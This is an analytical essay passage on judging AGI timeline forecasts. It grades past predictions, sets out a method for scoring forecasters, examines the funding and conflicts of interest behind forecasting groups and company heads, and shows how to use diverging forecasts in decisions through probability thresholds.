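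The individual results were mixed. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would reach 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. Time horizons grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the authors' model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the published graph, which contained an error. Readers saw the graph, so 0.66 is the fairer score for the published forecast.

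In August 2026 the group raised its estimate of the overall pace to between 70% and 90%. Part of the increase came from dropping some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, where progress had been slower than predicted. The new estimate is therefore not directly comparable with the earlier one.

Dividing the scenario's waiting time by the pace gives a new date. The scenario puts full coding automation around the start of 2027, about 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would take 32 months and arrive in December 2027. At 70% it would arrive in October 2027, and at 90% in March 2027. In their first grading, the authors also adjusted for an expected slowdown in the growth of computing power and staff, and arrived at mid-2028.

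None of this shows that the authors' own forecasts were too early, because their medians were later than the dates in the story. Eli Lifland's median for AGI was 2031 when the scenario came out, and even at 65% of the story's pace, superintelligence would arrive before then, in mid-2029.

The authors also judged that most of their predictions without numbers were on pace, but these are harder to check. They admit that one, about the written rules companies train their models to follow, was already true when published. They had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals and now put the lead at zero to two months. A reader objected that they didn't name the company they thought was leading.

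### Expired claims by company heads

Company heads have made fewer predictions that anyone can score. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent claims and had settled five by September. Three of the five came from company heads, and it marks all three as missed: Dario Amodei's claim that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The one success was a bet by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

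The site's headline figure, that one in five settled forecasts came true, means little as a success rate because the site deliberately picks the "loudest" predictions. Its verdicts also depend on how it interprets each prediction. *2025 in AI predictions*, a separate set of gradings, calls Musk's claim "mostly false" and adds that the claim is hard to evaluate because current AI's abilities are uneven.

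Amodei made a less famous but more accurate forecast in 2023, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that within two or three years, a person might talk to a model for an hour and find it much like a generally well-educated human. He was arguably right by that narrow test, but some readers understood him to mean AGI. When he later gave a date of 2026 or 2027 for far more capable AI, they accused him of postponing his forecast.

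### Todd's comparison

Todd's article of 24 October 2026 brings many of these results together. He concludes that over the previous 18 months, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Those who overestimated it were mostly company heads, and "only a little". He thinks someone would have done well by assuming that whatever company heads promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

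He scores his own forecasts alongside other people's and reports that he did better than most. That calls for some suspicion, but he is frank about his misses. In August 2025 he told the LEAP panel that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026, but it had already reached 40% by the end of 2025. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027. He says three of his formal forecasts are within the range he gave and two were much too slow. He also rates about three of his looser predictions from March 2025 as on track and three or four as too slow, but these ratings are harder to check because he set no test for the predictions in advance.

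The choice of questions matters more. The Forecasting Research Institute wrote the panel's questions, but Todd decided which results to discuss, and most of them concern benchmarks or revenue. The AI Digest group was too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified and expected three times as much public concern about technology as there turned out to be. It was almost exactly right about FrontierMath, so not everyone underestimated progress, even in mathematics.

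The period Todd covers also favoured anyone who expected fast progress. He explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend that had begun in 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was a reasonable guess, but it was less accurate than forecasts of faster progress. If progress had been slower, he would have done better than the forecasters who now look best.

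Todd acknowledges that the claimed solution of a Millennium Prize Problem may take several years to validate. The report that AI has solved hundreds of other open problems relies on OpenAI's own claims. If the proof fails, the AI Impacts respondents will not yet have been wrong about the mathematics. Todd's broader conclusion would still hold, because the Olympiad result, FrontierMath and the revenue figures don't depend on the proof.

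Most of the cautious forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Todd agreed with them, and they were right. For many people who call AI overhyped, the lack of such an effect is the main point. Todd's title is therefore correct about AI's abilities and the companies' revenue, but not about AI's effect on the economy so far.

His verdict on company heads has the least support. Something promised in six months that arrives in 18 has taken three times as long as promised. If the same factor applied to a forecast of AGI in two years, the wait would be up to six years, which is not a small error. Some of their claims have not come true yet, so nobody knows how late they will be, and an average that leaves them out will understate the delays.

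The finding that superforecasters predicted slower progress than experts has better evidence, because the 2022 tournament also supports it. But it may no longer apply, since by spring 2026 the panel's superforecasters expected both AGI and eight-hour time horizons earlier than its experts did. Readers who still move superforecasters' dates earlier because of the forecasters' record since 2022 may be correcting a mistake the superforecasters have already corrected.

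### Why good benchmark forecasts may not mean good AGI dates

Two people can expect the same benchmark scores and still disagree about AGI by decades. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has argued that AGI is several decades away. A crucial difference between them is how much they think benchmark scores reflect progress towards AGI. If both had correctly forecast a score of 40% on FrontierMath, their equal accuracy would not have helped a reader decide whose AGI timeline to believe.

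The available data suggest that short-term scores don't yet favour either earlier or later AGI forecasts. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast 2025 about as well as people who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the settled questions had almost no correlation with participants' views on long-term risks, though this evidence is indirect because those views concerned catastrophes rather than AGI dates.

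AI companies also compete to do well on benchmarks, and Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. A forecaster can therefore learn quite quickly how fast companies master a published test, but still have no experience predicting when AI will manage work that nobody has turned into a test. The AI Digest group did better on most of the benchmarks than on revenue, public concern and the risk that AI would help people make biological weapons.

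Following the same forecasters for longer would give better evidence. If those who were most accurate about 2024 are also most accurate about 2030, short-range skill carries over to forecasts made at least several years ahead. The 2022 tournament will allow this comparison when its next questions come due in 2030. It would be even more useful to ask people with early and late AGI dates to name something they disagree about that will be settled well before AGI, such as how much AI research will run without human help in 2028. The result would show one side to be wrong about something closer to AGI than a test score.

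One of the tournament's questions, whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists, comes close to a forecast of AGI itself. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, that would be strong evidence in the experts' favour, because they thought it nine times as likely. If he doesn't, the result will hardly distinguish the two groups, since superforecasters gave that outcome 99% and experts 91%. A year that passes without AGI is weak evidence about who was right, unless somebody was confident that it would arrive by then.

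### Scoring a forecaster

1. Collect all the dated predictions the person made over some period, including the forgotten ones. A list of famous successes or failures is not a record.
2. Write down what would count as right for each prediction before looking up what happened. Armstrong and Sotala suggest hiding the author's name as well.
3. Score only what is settled. "On track" is itself a forecast.
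4. For a date or quantity, record how far off it was and in which direction. For a probability, subtract it from 1 if the event happened or from 0 if it didn't, and square the result. The average of these squares is called the Brier score. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.
5. Compare the result with a simple extension of the trend, and with other people who answered the same questions at the same time.
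6. Treat several results with one cause, such as a single new model that breaks four records, as little more than one result.

A single failed forecast is weak evidence of how good someone is at giving probabilities. One person quoted in *2025 in AI predictions* gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. None did, so the forecast's Brier score is 0.36, but even a well-calibrated forecaster's 60% forecasts fail about four times in ten.

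A vague claim should be judged on both its weakest and its strongest reasonable reading. If both give the same verdict, that verdict can be used. The verdicts differ for Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human, which was true long ago if it meant better than everyone at some tasks, but false at the end of 2025 if it meant better at all of them. Claims like this should be marked "unclear" and counted separately, with no partial credit. If most of a forecaster's predictions are unclear, the forecaster has too little of a record to judge.

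Each part of a prediction should be judged separately. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years. The AI Forecast Ledger marks this as missed because the number of American radiologists rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023. That increase is a good reason to reject his advice, but testing his forecast would mean comparing the error rates of radiologists and machines reading scans in 2021.

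*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) checks the record of a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade, and states what evidence would change each verdict. Only the failed prediction, that open-source models would fade, is settled, so an overall mark would be premature. If the essay's author had claimed that all eight predictions would come true, this one failure would have been enough to prove that claim wrong.

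## Weighing what the author stands to gain

Few long-range AGI forecasts have reached their predicted dates, so people often judge forecasters by their motives instead of their records. A forecaster's motive can't show that a date is wrong, but the date is weak evidence if the forecaster would have given it whatever they believed.

### Company heads

Predicting that AGI will come soon helps the head of an AI company raise money. In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion (Fortune, 2026). Investors who pay that much are largely buying future profits, which look bigger if AI will soon do most office work. The company's leaders gain too. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* repeats a Forbes estimate that each of Anthropic's seven co-founders owns about 1.8% of the company, or about $17 billion at May's valuation. All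 seven have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which would still leave each with more than $3 billion.

Early dates also help with recruitment, because an engineer who expects AGI within three years will value shares in a company that might build it. They also give politicians more reason to listen to such a company. Anthropic has given $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who support AI safety regulation, and regulation seems more urgent if powerful AI is close. New rules would cost Anthropic money but might cost smaller rivals more, so we can't tell from the donation whether regulation would help or hurt the company overall.

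Forecasters can also have reasons to give a later date or none at all. An early date can lead to rules that a company doesn't want, and it can be proved wrong in public, as Elon Musk's was. Sarma and colleagues see pressures both to exaggerate and to withhold figures on how much AI speeds up AI research. Researchers at the leading companies have an incentive to emphasise AI's contribution, while the companies may be reluctant to release their measurements because they fear regulators and bad publicity.

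Company staff seem to believe in their product. In February 2026 Anthropic allowed current and former employees to sell up to $6 billion of shares, but according to Transformer, buyers reportedly struggled to find sellers. An employee who thought hype had inflated the price would have had good reason to sell. The reluctance to sell is evidence against widespread deliberate exaggeration, though it doesn't show that staff are right about AGI. They may also simply have expected a higher price once the company went public.

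### Who pays the forecasting groups

Non-profits need donors, and donors give more readily to urgent causes, so a group that works on the dangers of AGI has some reason to prefer early dates. Five groups supply many of the forecasts and data in this debate, and a few donors support more than one of them.

The largest of these donors is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Most of the $7 billion it has given away came from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). Good Ventures is the couple's foundation. Another donor, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), gets much of its money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

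| Group | Main disclosed donors | Other ties to know about |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Open Philanthropy, SFF | Works from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety non-profit |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Open Philanthropy | Does commissioned research to guide Coefficient Giving's grants |
| Epoch AI | Coefficient Giving | Does paid work for AI companies and owns AI shares |
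| METR | Many foundations and individuals | Uses AI companies' models free of charge |
| AI Futures Project | SFF and one large individual donor | Does not name the individual |

AI Impacts lists its donors without amounts, but a funder's records give some. Good Ventures' *AI Impacts* records a grant of $345,000 in August 2023 for the survey of AI researchers. Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute* records $10.08 million over three years from February 2025, and Open Philanthropy also recommended $1.07 million for the institute's panel of AI experts. The survey and panel grants both came under a programme on potential risks from advanced AI, so a funder that worries about AI has paid for two of the best-known sources of AGI dates.

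The panel's forecast would do little to help Coefficient Giving make AGI seem urgent, if that were its aim. The median expert puts AGI at 2050, assuming it arrives this century, which is far later than any company head's date. It is also later than the 2040 that Ajeya Cotra gave in 2022, when she worked for the funder. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey don't depend on the grant for their living, so the funder probably has most influence over which questions researchers ask, and there would be less public data on AGI dates if nobody had worried about AGI.

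Epoch AI relies on one donor, Coefficient Giving, much more heavily than a glance at its list of supporters suggests. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists $47.8 million in grants from Coefficient Giving, about 96% of all the donations for which the page gives an amount. Almost half of the $47.8 million came in a single grant in October 2026. Epoch AI also earns money from contracts, but doesn't publish their value. Its clients have included OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, as well as the investors Bridgewater and Sequoia Capital. It requires full editorial independence over anything it publishes from this work.

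Epoch AI also invests some of its money in AI and semiconductor shares, as part of a wider portfolio. It says gains on these shares would give it more to spend in the futures where its work matters most. That is a sensible hedge, but it means Epoch AI becomes richer if investors grow more excited about AI. The group does not commit to an AGI date, so any bias would have to enter through its choice of data and models, much of which outsiders can check.

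METR has stricter rules. It takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations made by employees of the leading ones or at those employees' direction. In March 2026 it had told Transformer about a narrower ban, which covered companies, their executives and people with whom METR works directly on major decisions about risk, though it said its practice was usually stricter. METR still depends on AI companies for a significant amount of free model use. Several provide it even when METR isn't carrying out an evaluation for them, according to its founder, writing as elizabethbarnes on the Effective Altruism Forum. A company could withdraw that access after an unwelcome report.

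The AI Futures Project announced in September 2025 that it had received $1.44 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and $3.05 million from private donors. Its home page lists SFF and a major individual donor as its main supporters but doesn't name the donor, so readers can't check whether that person owns shares in an AI company.

### The donors' ties to AI companies

Some of the named donors have invested in Anthropic, an AI company. Tallinn led its first large funding round, of $124 million, in May 2021, and Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, also took part, according to MergerLinks' *Jaan Tallinn led a $124m Series A funding round in Anthropic* (2021). Schmidt's foundation, Schmidt Sciences, supports METR and Epoch AI. All five groups in the table have therefore received money linked to at least one early investor in Anthropic, although the 2021 deal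 doesn't show what any of the three men owns today.

AI Impacts also once had an indirect link to Anthropic through the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. By July 2022 AI Impacts had received $250,000 from the Future Fund, according to EA Forum's *AI Impacts (Organisation)*. The fund belonged to FTX's charitable arm, and FTX had invested $500 million in Anthropic. FTX collapsed later that year. Its stake in Anthropic sold for $884 million, which went towards repaying customers, according to Fortune (2025).

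Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021 and now works at Anthropic, where his wife, Daniela Amodei, is president. Newsio reports that Good Ventures made a $30 million donation to OpenAI in 2017, spread over three years. OpenAI was then a non-profit, so the money was not an investment.

It is hard to say which way these ties bias forecasts, so a donor's investments are a poor guide to what the groups he funds will conclude. A donor with Anthropic shares gains if forecasts excite investors and loses if they lead to a ban. The AI Futures Project, which has received money from Tallinn's fund, published a plan to hold back superintelligence until 2040, which would probably reduce the value of any AI company.

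Future donations may matter more than past ones. Transformer put the combined pledges of Anthropic's co-founders at $37.8 billion, based on a company valuation of $380 billion that has since more than doubled. Karnofsky has written that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for the kinds of non-profit that might review the company's safety claims. A forecaster who hopes for such a donation has a reason not to offend the donors, who mostly seem to expect powerful AI soon. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith that his organisation is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". Transformer, which reported many of these ties, discloses that Coefficient Giving is its own main funder.

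### OpenAI and the FrontierMath test

The best-documented conflict of interest among these groups involves OpenAI's funding of a test by Epoch AI, and concealing the funding did more damage than the funding itself. Epoch AI released the test, a set of very hard mathematics problems called FrontierMath, in November 2024 without mentioning that OpenAI had paid for it. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, when earlier models had managed about 2%. Epoch AI added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its paper the same day. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying, or that OpenAI could see most of the problems and solutions.

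Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, replied to the criticism in January 2025 and accepted that the group had made a mistake. Its contract had prevented it from disclosing the arrangement until about the time of o3's launch, and he thought the group should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally. Epoch AI was also keeping a set of problems that OpenAI had not seen, to check scores independently.

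None of this shows that OpenAI cheated. The version of o3 that OpenAI released to the public in April 2025 scored only about 10% when Epoch AI tested it, but OpenAI's earlier test had used a different version and more computing power. The case matters for AGI dates because forecasters treat scores on tests like FrontierMath as evidence of progress, and they could not allow for a conflict of interest they didn't know about. Epoch AI now lists the contract, along with two further FrontierMath projects for OpenAI in 2026, and promises to disclose sponsorship and data access. Readers who see a record score can ask who paid for the test, who has seen the answers and whether anyone has repeated the result on problems the company has never had access to.

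### Academics and sceptics

People who expect AGI late, or never, also have interests to protect. A professor who predicts AGI for 2070 will probably never have to answer for it, whereas a forecast of next year would make them look foolish within a year if it proved wrong. Colleagues also tend to respect caution. An economist who has spent a career studying how slowly electricity spread through factories has a professional stake in comparing AI to electricity. A writer known for calling AI overhyped would lose readers and some pride by changing sides.

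Critics of hype can also have a professional stake in how forecasts turn out. Belsunces Gonçalves presents his concept of "deep hype" as a contribution to "hype studies", a field whose first conference took place at his university in September 2025. He would lose his central example if AGI arrived in 2028.

Reviewers also have an interest in more research. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments and philanthropists pay for more independent testing of AI, and name RAND, their employer, among the organisations that already do some of it. Philanthropic gifts helped to pay for their review, though RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), RAND has also received support for testing AI for misuse through the Audacious Project, a collaborative fund housed at the conference organiser TED. The recommendation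 may still be right, but a reader would discount it as they would a company head's request for cheaper electricity.

### Exaggeration, selection and shared assumptions

A whole group can give dates that are too early without anyone in it being dishonest. In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 students expect AGI within 20 years and 800 don't. If 30% of the believers and 5% of the others go into AI research, the field gains 60 believers and 40 doubters. In a survey of these 100 new researchers, 60% would say they expect AGI within 20 years, compared with 20% of the original students.

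AI Impacts made this argument in an early analysis, which concluded that selection probably makes experts' dates too early, perhaps by decades. Its main evidence was the 18-year gap between the median dates of AGI researchers and other AI researchers. Selection would produce such a gap, but the gap would also appear if the AGI researchers knew more. Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking students for their dates before they choose a field and again several years later. Selection is at work if the students who enter AI already gave early dates in the first survey. If their dates move earlier only after they enter the field, they have learned something or adopted their colleagues' views.

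Forecasters may also predict what they hope to live to see. In 1993 Pattie Maes of MIT compared when her colleagues were born with when they had publicly predicted that people would copy their minds into computers. Each had predicted that the technology would arrive around their own seventieth birthday. The writer Kevin Kelly later named this pattern the Maes–Garreau law, after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, but he had only anecdotal evidence for it.

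Armstrong and Sotala's larger collection of predictions doesn't support the law, because few of the dates fell near the end of the predictor's expected life. Comparing dates with life expectancy is a poor test of the weaker claim that people predict AI within their own lifetimes, because a 35-year-old who gives a date 20 years ahead will probably live to see it, whatever her reasons for choosing it. A better test would compare forecasters aged 65 and 35 with the same training, to see whether the older ones give dates fewer years ahead.

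Shared assumptions are harder to detect than exaggeration or selection, because everyone in the group finds them obvious. The people who produce AGI forecasts know one another. Cotra moved from Open Philanthropy to METR, where Ryan Greenblatt, who published his own timeline estimates in 2025, now also works. Epoch AI built a software benchmark for METR, and the AI Futures Project uses METR's measurements in its model. Cotra and Daniel Kokotajlo commented on drafts of the RAND review, as did Arvind Narayanan, a prominent sceptic. Much of the concern about AGI developed within effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing as much good as possible with a given sum. Transformer reported that nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for a single effective altruism conference in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence laboratory combined.

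Coefficient Giving has conceded that it provides a large share of the money for AI safety and has invited other funders to correct its blind spots. Members of the AI safety community disagree about dates. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's and Eli Lifland's AGI forecasts were four years apart. But the community largely agrees on many points that outsiders dispute, such as how much automated programming would speed up AI research. Early dates from three of these groups are therefore not three independent pieces of evidence.

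### The "deep hype" argument about dates

Belsunces Gonçalves applies his theory of deep hype to AGI dates. He argues that industry leaders combine early dates, which attract money, with vague or distant ones, which are hard to check and so protect them from failure. Because AGI is vaguely defined, they can also renew a promise that has failed, which is much harder for the promoter of a narrowly defined product such as insulin.

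Venture capital is central to Belsunces Gonçalves's argument. He writes that investors in young companies need stories about enormous future markets and explicitly encourage founders to promise too much. Such stories are also easier to produce than facts. He concludes that forecast dates often move because companies need to raise money and stay ahead of their rivals.

His evidence for that last claim is weak. He lists statements by several people. In 2011, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. Sam Altman wrote in September 2024 that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, and a month later Dario Amodei gave 2026 as his earliest date for powerful AI. Because each person was forecasting a different milestone, the list doesn't show that anyone's date moved, let alone that it moved because of a funding round. Three thousand days from September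 2024 is late 2032, and Legg had chosen 2028 long before the industry's largest investments.

Amodei's own statements fit the theory better. In October 2024 his earliest date was a little over a year away, and in January 2026, a few weeks before Anthropic completed a large funding round, it was still one to two years away. A promoter would keep the date at that distance, but so would an honest forecaster who had not ruled out rapid progress but had not yet seen it.

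A researcher could test Belsunces Gonçalves's theory by collecting every dated statement each company head has made about one milestone and comparing those from the three months before a funding round with the rest. She would have to subtract any change in outsiders' forecasts over the same months, because a breakthrough both attracts investors and gives honest people a reason to expect AGI sooner. If the company heads' predicted dates still moved earlier before funding rounds, that would be good evidence for the theory.

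A financial motive for a forecast does not show that its dates are wrong. A drug company profits by claiming that its drug works, and the claim is sometimes true. People without shares in AI companies, including the academics who answer the AI Impacts survey, have also moved their dates earlier since 2022, and a wish to raise funding can't explain their shift.

Some insiders have also spoken against their own interest. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, at the risk of losing shares that by his own account made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let its former staff keep their shares. Belsunces Gonçalves can reply that warnings make AI companies look more important. That may explain why a company head warns about AGI and goes on building it, but it explains much less well why someone would resign and risk his savings.

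Kokotajlo's interests have changed since then, because his current organisation uses its forecasts to raise money. Yet between April 2025 and January 2026, while the group was seeking donations, he moved his median date for AGI later by two and a half years. The revision brought the group mocking headlines. He probably would not have chosen that date if he had been trying to attract donors.

### When a forecast changes the outcome

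A forecaster's interests matter more if the forecast can help make itself true. Moore's law is the standard example of this effect, called reflexivity. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year and predicted that this would continue for a decade. In 1975 he revised the pace to a doubling every two years.

From the 1990s the semiconductor industry turned the trend into published roadmaps, which set out how small the parts of a chip should be each year. Firms that made chip-printing machines could invest in the next generation because they expected chip makers to need it on time, and chip makers could plan new factories because they expected the machines to be ready. The forecast had become a schedule, which each firm kept to partly because it expected the others to.

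The roadmaps can't explain the whole trend, which began about 30 years before they did. They also couldn't remove physical limits, and progress slowed in the 2010s as components approached the size of a few dozen atoms. The last international roadmap in that series appeared in 2016.

OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 resembles those roadmaps because the company can direct staff and computing power towards it. But chip makers knew what they had to shrink and could measure it every year. Nobody has a comparable specification for AGI, so a date that people believe can bring in money without helping developers work out what to build.

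AGI forecasts may also defeat themselves, if governments take an early date seriously and slow development down. A simple formula covers both effects. Suppose that investors and governments expect AGI in 2045 and that, if nothing changed their minds, it would arrive in 2040. A prominent new forecast then changes their behaviour:

actual year = 2040 − r × (2045 − forecast year)

Here r is how many years sooner AGI arrives for each year that the new forecast is earlier than 2045. It is positive if the forecast mainly attracts investment and negative if it mainly provokes restrictions. The figures in the table are invented and rounded.

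| Reaction to the forecast | AGI arrives, after a forecast of 2030 | Forecast that would come true |
|---|---|---|
| None (r = 0) | 2040 | 2040 |
| Money and staff pour in (r = 0.25) | 2036 | 2038 |
| Governments slow development (r = −0.25) | 2044 | 2041 |

In the middle row, a promoter who forecasts AGI for 2030 brings it forward by almost four years and is still wrong by six. An exaggerated forecast can therefore raise money and still be inaccurate. In the last row, the forecast misses by 14 years, partly because people listened to it. The AI Futures Project avoids part of this problem by assuming that nobody deliberately slows development.

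Nobody has measured r for AGI. The AI Futures Project reports about a million visitors to the *AI 2027* website and two people who said one of its simulation exercises led them to change careers. US Vice President JD Vance reportedly read the scenario. A few influential readers could matter more than many others, but this evidence of attention doesn't show whether AGI will come sooner or later as a result.

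### Discounting a forecast without dismissing it

When a company head stands to gain from his forecast, giving his date less weight is safer than adding a few years to it, as some readers do. Adding years assumes we know how much he exaggerates, and nobody has measured that. How much weight the date deserves depends on how much more likely he would be to name it if it were right than if it were wrong.

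Suppose a reader gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2030 and then hears one of three statements. She estimates how likely she would be to hear that statement if AGI will arrive by 2030 and if it won't, then uses Bayes' rule to update her probability. The estimates are invented.

| Statement | Chance of hearing it if AGI will arrive by 2030 | Chance of hearing it if it won't | Reader's new probability |
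|---|---|---|---|
| A company head says AGI will arrive by 2030 | 90% | 60% | 39% |
| An informed person with no stake says the same | 60% | 20% | 56% |
| A company head says AGI will not arrive by 2030 | 5% | 30% | 7% |

For the first statement, the calculation is (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6), which gives about 39%. The company head's statement raises her estimate only a little, from 30%, because she thinks he would probably have said it anyway. If he says the opposite, she should change her mind a great deal, as she should when a well-known sceptic moves a date earlier. When a second company head repeats the first one's claim, she should hardly update again, because the second has the same reasons for making it.

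An author's interest usually affects some parts of a forecast more than others. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose future they predict, but readers often have to use forecasts that are less independent. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project based its forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 on METR's investigation at Anthropic. The selection of evidence deserves the most suspicion, because Anthropic decided what METR could publish and gains if investors believe that its research is accelerating. METR's calculation of the speed-up deserves less, because METR takes no money from the company and outsiders can compare the result with public benchmark scores. The AI Futures Project's own interest could affect the last step, in which the group converts the speed-up into a year. Readers can test this step by putting their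 own assumptions into the published model and seeing how far the date moves.

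## Using forecasts that disagree to make a decision

Readers who have checked the forecasters' records and allowed for their interests may still have several credible dates decades apart. They can rarely wait for forecasters to agree, because a pension contribution or a government budget is due first. Most decisions depend on the chance that AGI arrives before a particular year, rather than on an exact date, and it is often enough to know whether that chance is above or below a certain level.

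### Bringing the forecasts into one form

Forecasts should be compared for a year that matters to the decision, such as the year a loan ends or a new college would open. Using 2035 as an example, the table shows the chance that AGI will arrive by the end of that year according to six forecasts. The values in the last column are estimates, interpolated between the published figures or extrapolated just beyond them. 80,000 Hours collected the figures for AI researchers, superforecasters and Metaculus.

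| Forecast | Milestone | Published figures | Chance by the end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | AGI, non-physical work only | 80% before 2100; if so, 25% by 2039 | 10–15% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | HLMI, including physical work | 25% by about 2032, 50% by 2047 | about 30% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AGI as Metaculus defines it | 25% by 2048 | under 25% |
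| Metaculus users, February 2026 | AGI as Metaculus defines it | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 | 55–60% |
| Eli Lifland, April 2026 | AGI at the level of top experts | 50% by about mid-2033 | over 50% |
| Dario Amodei, January 2026 | Powerful AI | As little as one to two years away | cannot be converted |

The superforecasters and the Metaculus users forecast the same event, so differing definitions can't explain why the dates by which they give AGI a 25% chance are 19 years apart. The superforecasters answered in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and Metaculus's median was still about 50 years away in 2020. In 2023 Samotsvety, a forecasting team with an excellent record on current affairs, used the same definition and gave AGI about a 28% chance by 2030. Someone deciding in 2026 should drop the superforecasters' 2022 forecast.

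Amodei's statement doesn't include a probability, so it can't be converted. A median alone can be converted only partly. For example, Lifland's median shows that he puts the chance by 2035 above 50%, but not whether he would say 52% or 70%.

A forecast of a different milestone can still set an upper or lower limit on the probability of the one you care about. HLMI includes physical work, so a researcher who gives it a 30% chance by 2035 should give at least 30% to AI that can do all desk work by then. Someone who gives the automated coder a 60% chance by 2030 should give AGI at most 60% by that date. These limits hold only within one person's forecasts, and only if that person is consistent. The AI researchers as a group were not consistent. They put full automation of labour decades after HLMI, although the two should arrive at about the same time.

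A forecast that assumes a condition also has to be converted into an overall chance. If a forecaster gives AGI a 70% chance by 2035, assuming nobody slows development, and the reader sees a 40% chance of a slowdown long enough to delay AGI past 2035, the overall chance is 0.6 × 70%, or 42%. A reader who has no idea how likely a slowdown is can't do this conversion.

### Why an average date misleads

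Averaging the published medians hides the disagreement and gives a date for no particular event. Sarma and colleagues advise against averaging forecasts and instead group forecasters by how they think AI will progress. "Scaling maximalists" expect more computing power to produce AGI by the late 2020s or early 2030s. "Paradigm shift advocates" think today's methods also need new ideas, which could take until the 2030s or past the 2050s. "Economic skeptics" may agree with either camp about the technology, but they expect the economy to change only in the 2040s or later.

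If a decision needs a single figure, averaging forecasters' probabilities for the same event and year is better than averaging their median dates. Suppose one forecaster has a median of 2030 and gives AGI a 70% chance by 2035, while another has a median of 2056 and gives it a 6% chance. The average of the medians is 2043, which makes AGI by 2035 look unlikely. With equal trust in both forecasters, the average probability is 38%. This is the right figure to use because the expected benefit of preparing rises in proportion to the probability.

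Forecasts that rely on the same data should count as one forecast. If four forecasters start from METR's time horizons and each say 60%, and a fifth uses other evidence and says 10%, the simple average is 50%. Counting the four as one gives 35%. The right weight for the four is probably somewhere between one forecast and four, since they may also have used their own judgement. Sarma and colleagues are not quite consistent about this. They treat the shift towards earlier dates as a stronger signal because it appears across "independent" methods, but they also warn that forecasting groups and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes.

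### The threshold method

Suppose that preparing for AGI costs C whether or not it arrives, and avoids a loss of L if it arrives by the chosen year. If p is the probability of that, the expected gain from preparing is

p × L − C

which is positive when p is greater than C ÷ L. That ratio is the threshold. Working it out before looking at any forecasts makes it harder to pick the forecaster who supports what one already wanted to do.

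In an invented example, an accountant is considering a course that would help her move to work that AI is less likely to take over. The course costs a month's pay, and she expects it to save her eight months' pay if AGI arrives by 2035. The course is therefore worth its cost if the chance of AGI by then is above 1 ÷ 8, or 12.5%. The AI researchers' 30% and the Metaculus users' 55–60% are both well above that, so she can take the course without deciding which forecast is right.

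The institute's experts put the chance at 10–15%, which is too close to the threshold to settle whether she should take the course. But a wrong choice costs little when the probability is that close. If the true chance is 10%, taking the course costs her an expected 0.2 months' pay, or about four working days' pay, while if it is 30%, she gains an expected 1.4 months' pay.

In the second invented example, a man is thinking of stopping saving for his pension. If AGI makes savings worthless before he retires, he gains 1 by having spent the money earlier. If it doesn't, he loses 8 by being poorer in old age. Stopping is the better choice only if p × 1 is greater than (1 − p) × 8, where p is the probability that AGI makes savings worthless before he retires. That requires p to be above 8 ÷ 9, or about 89%.

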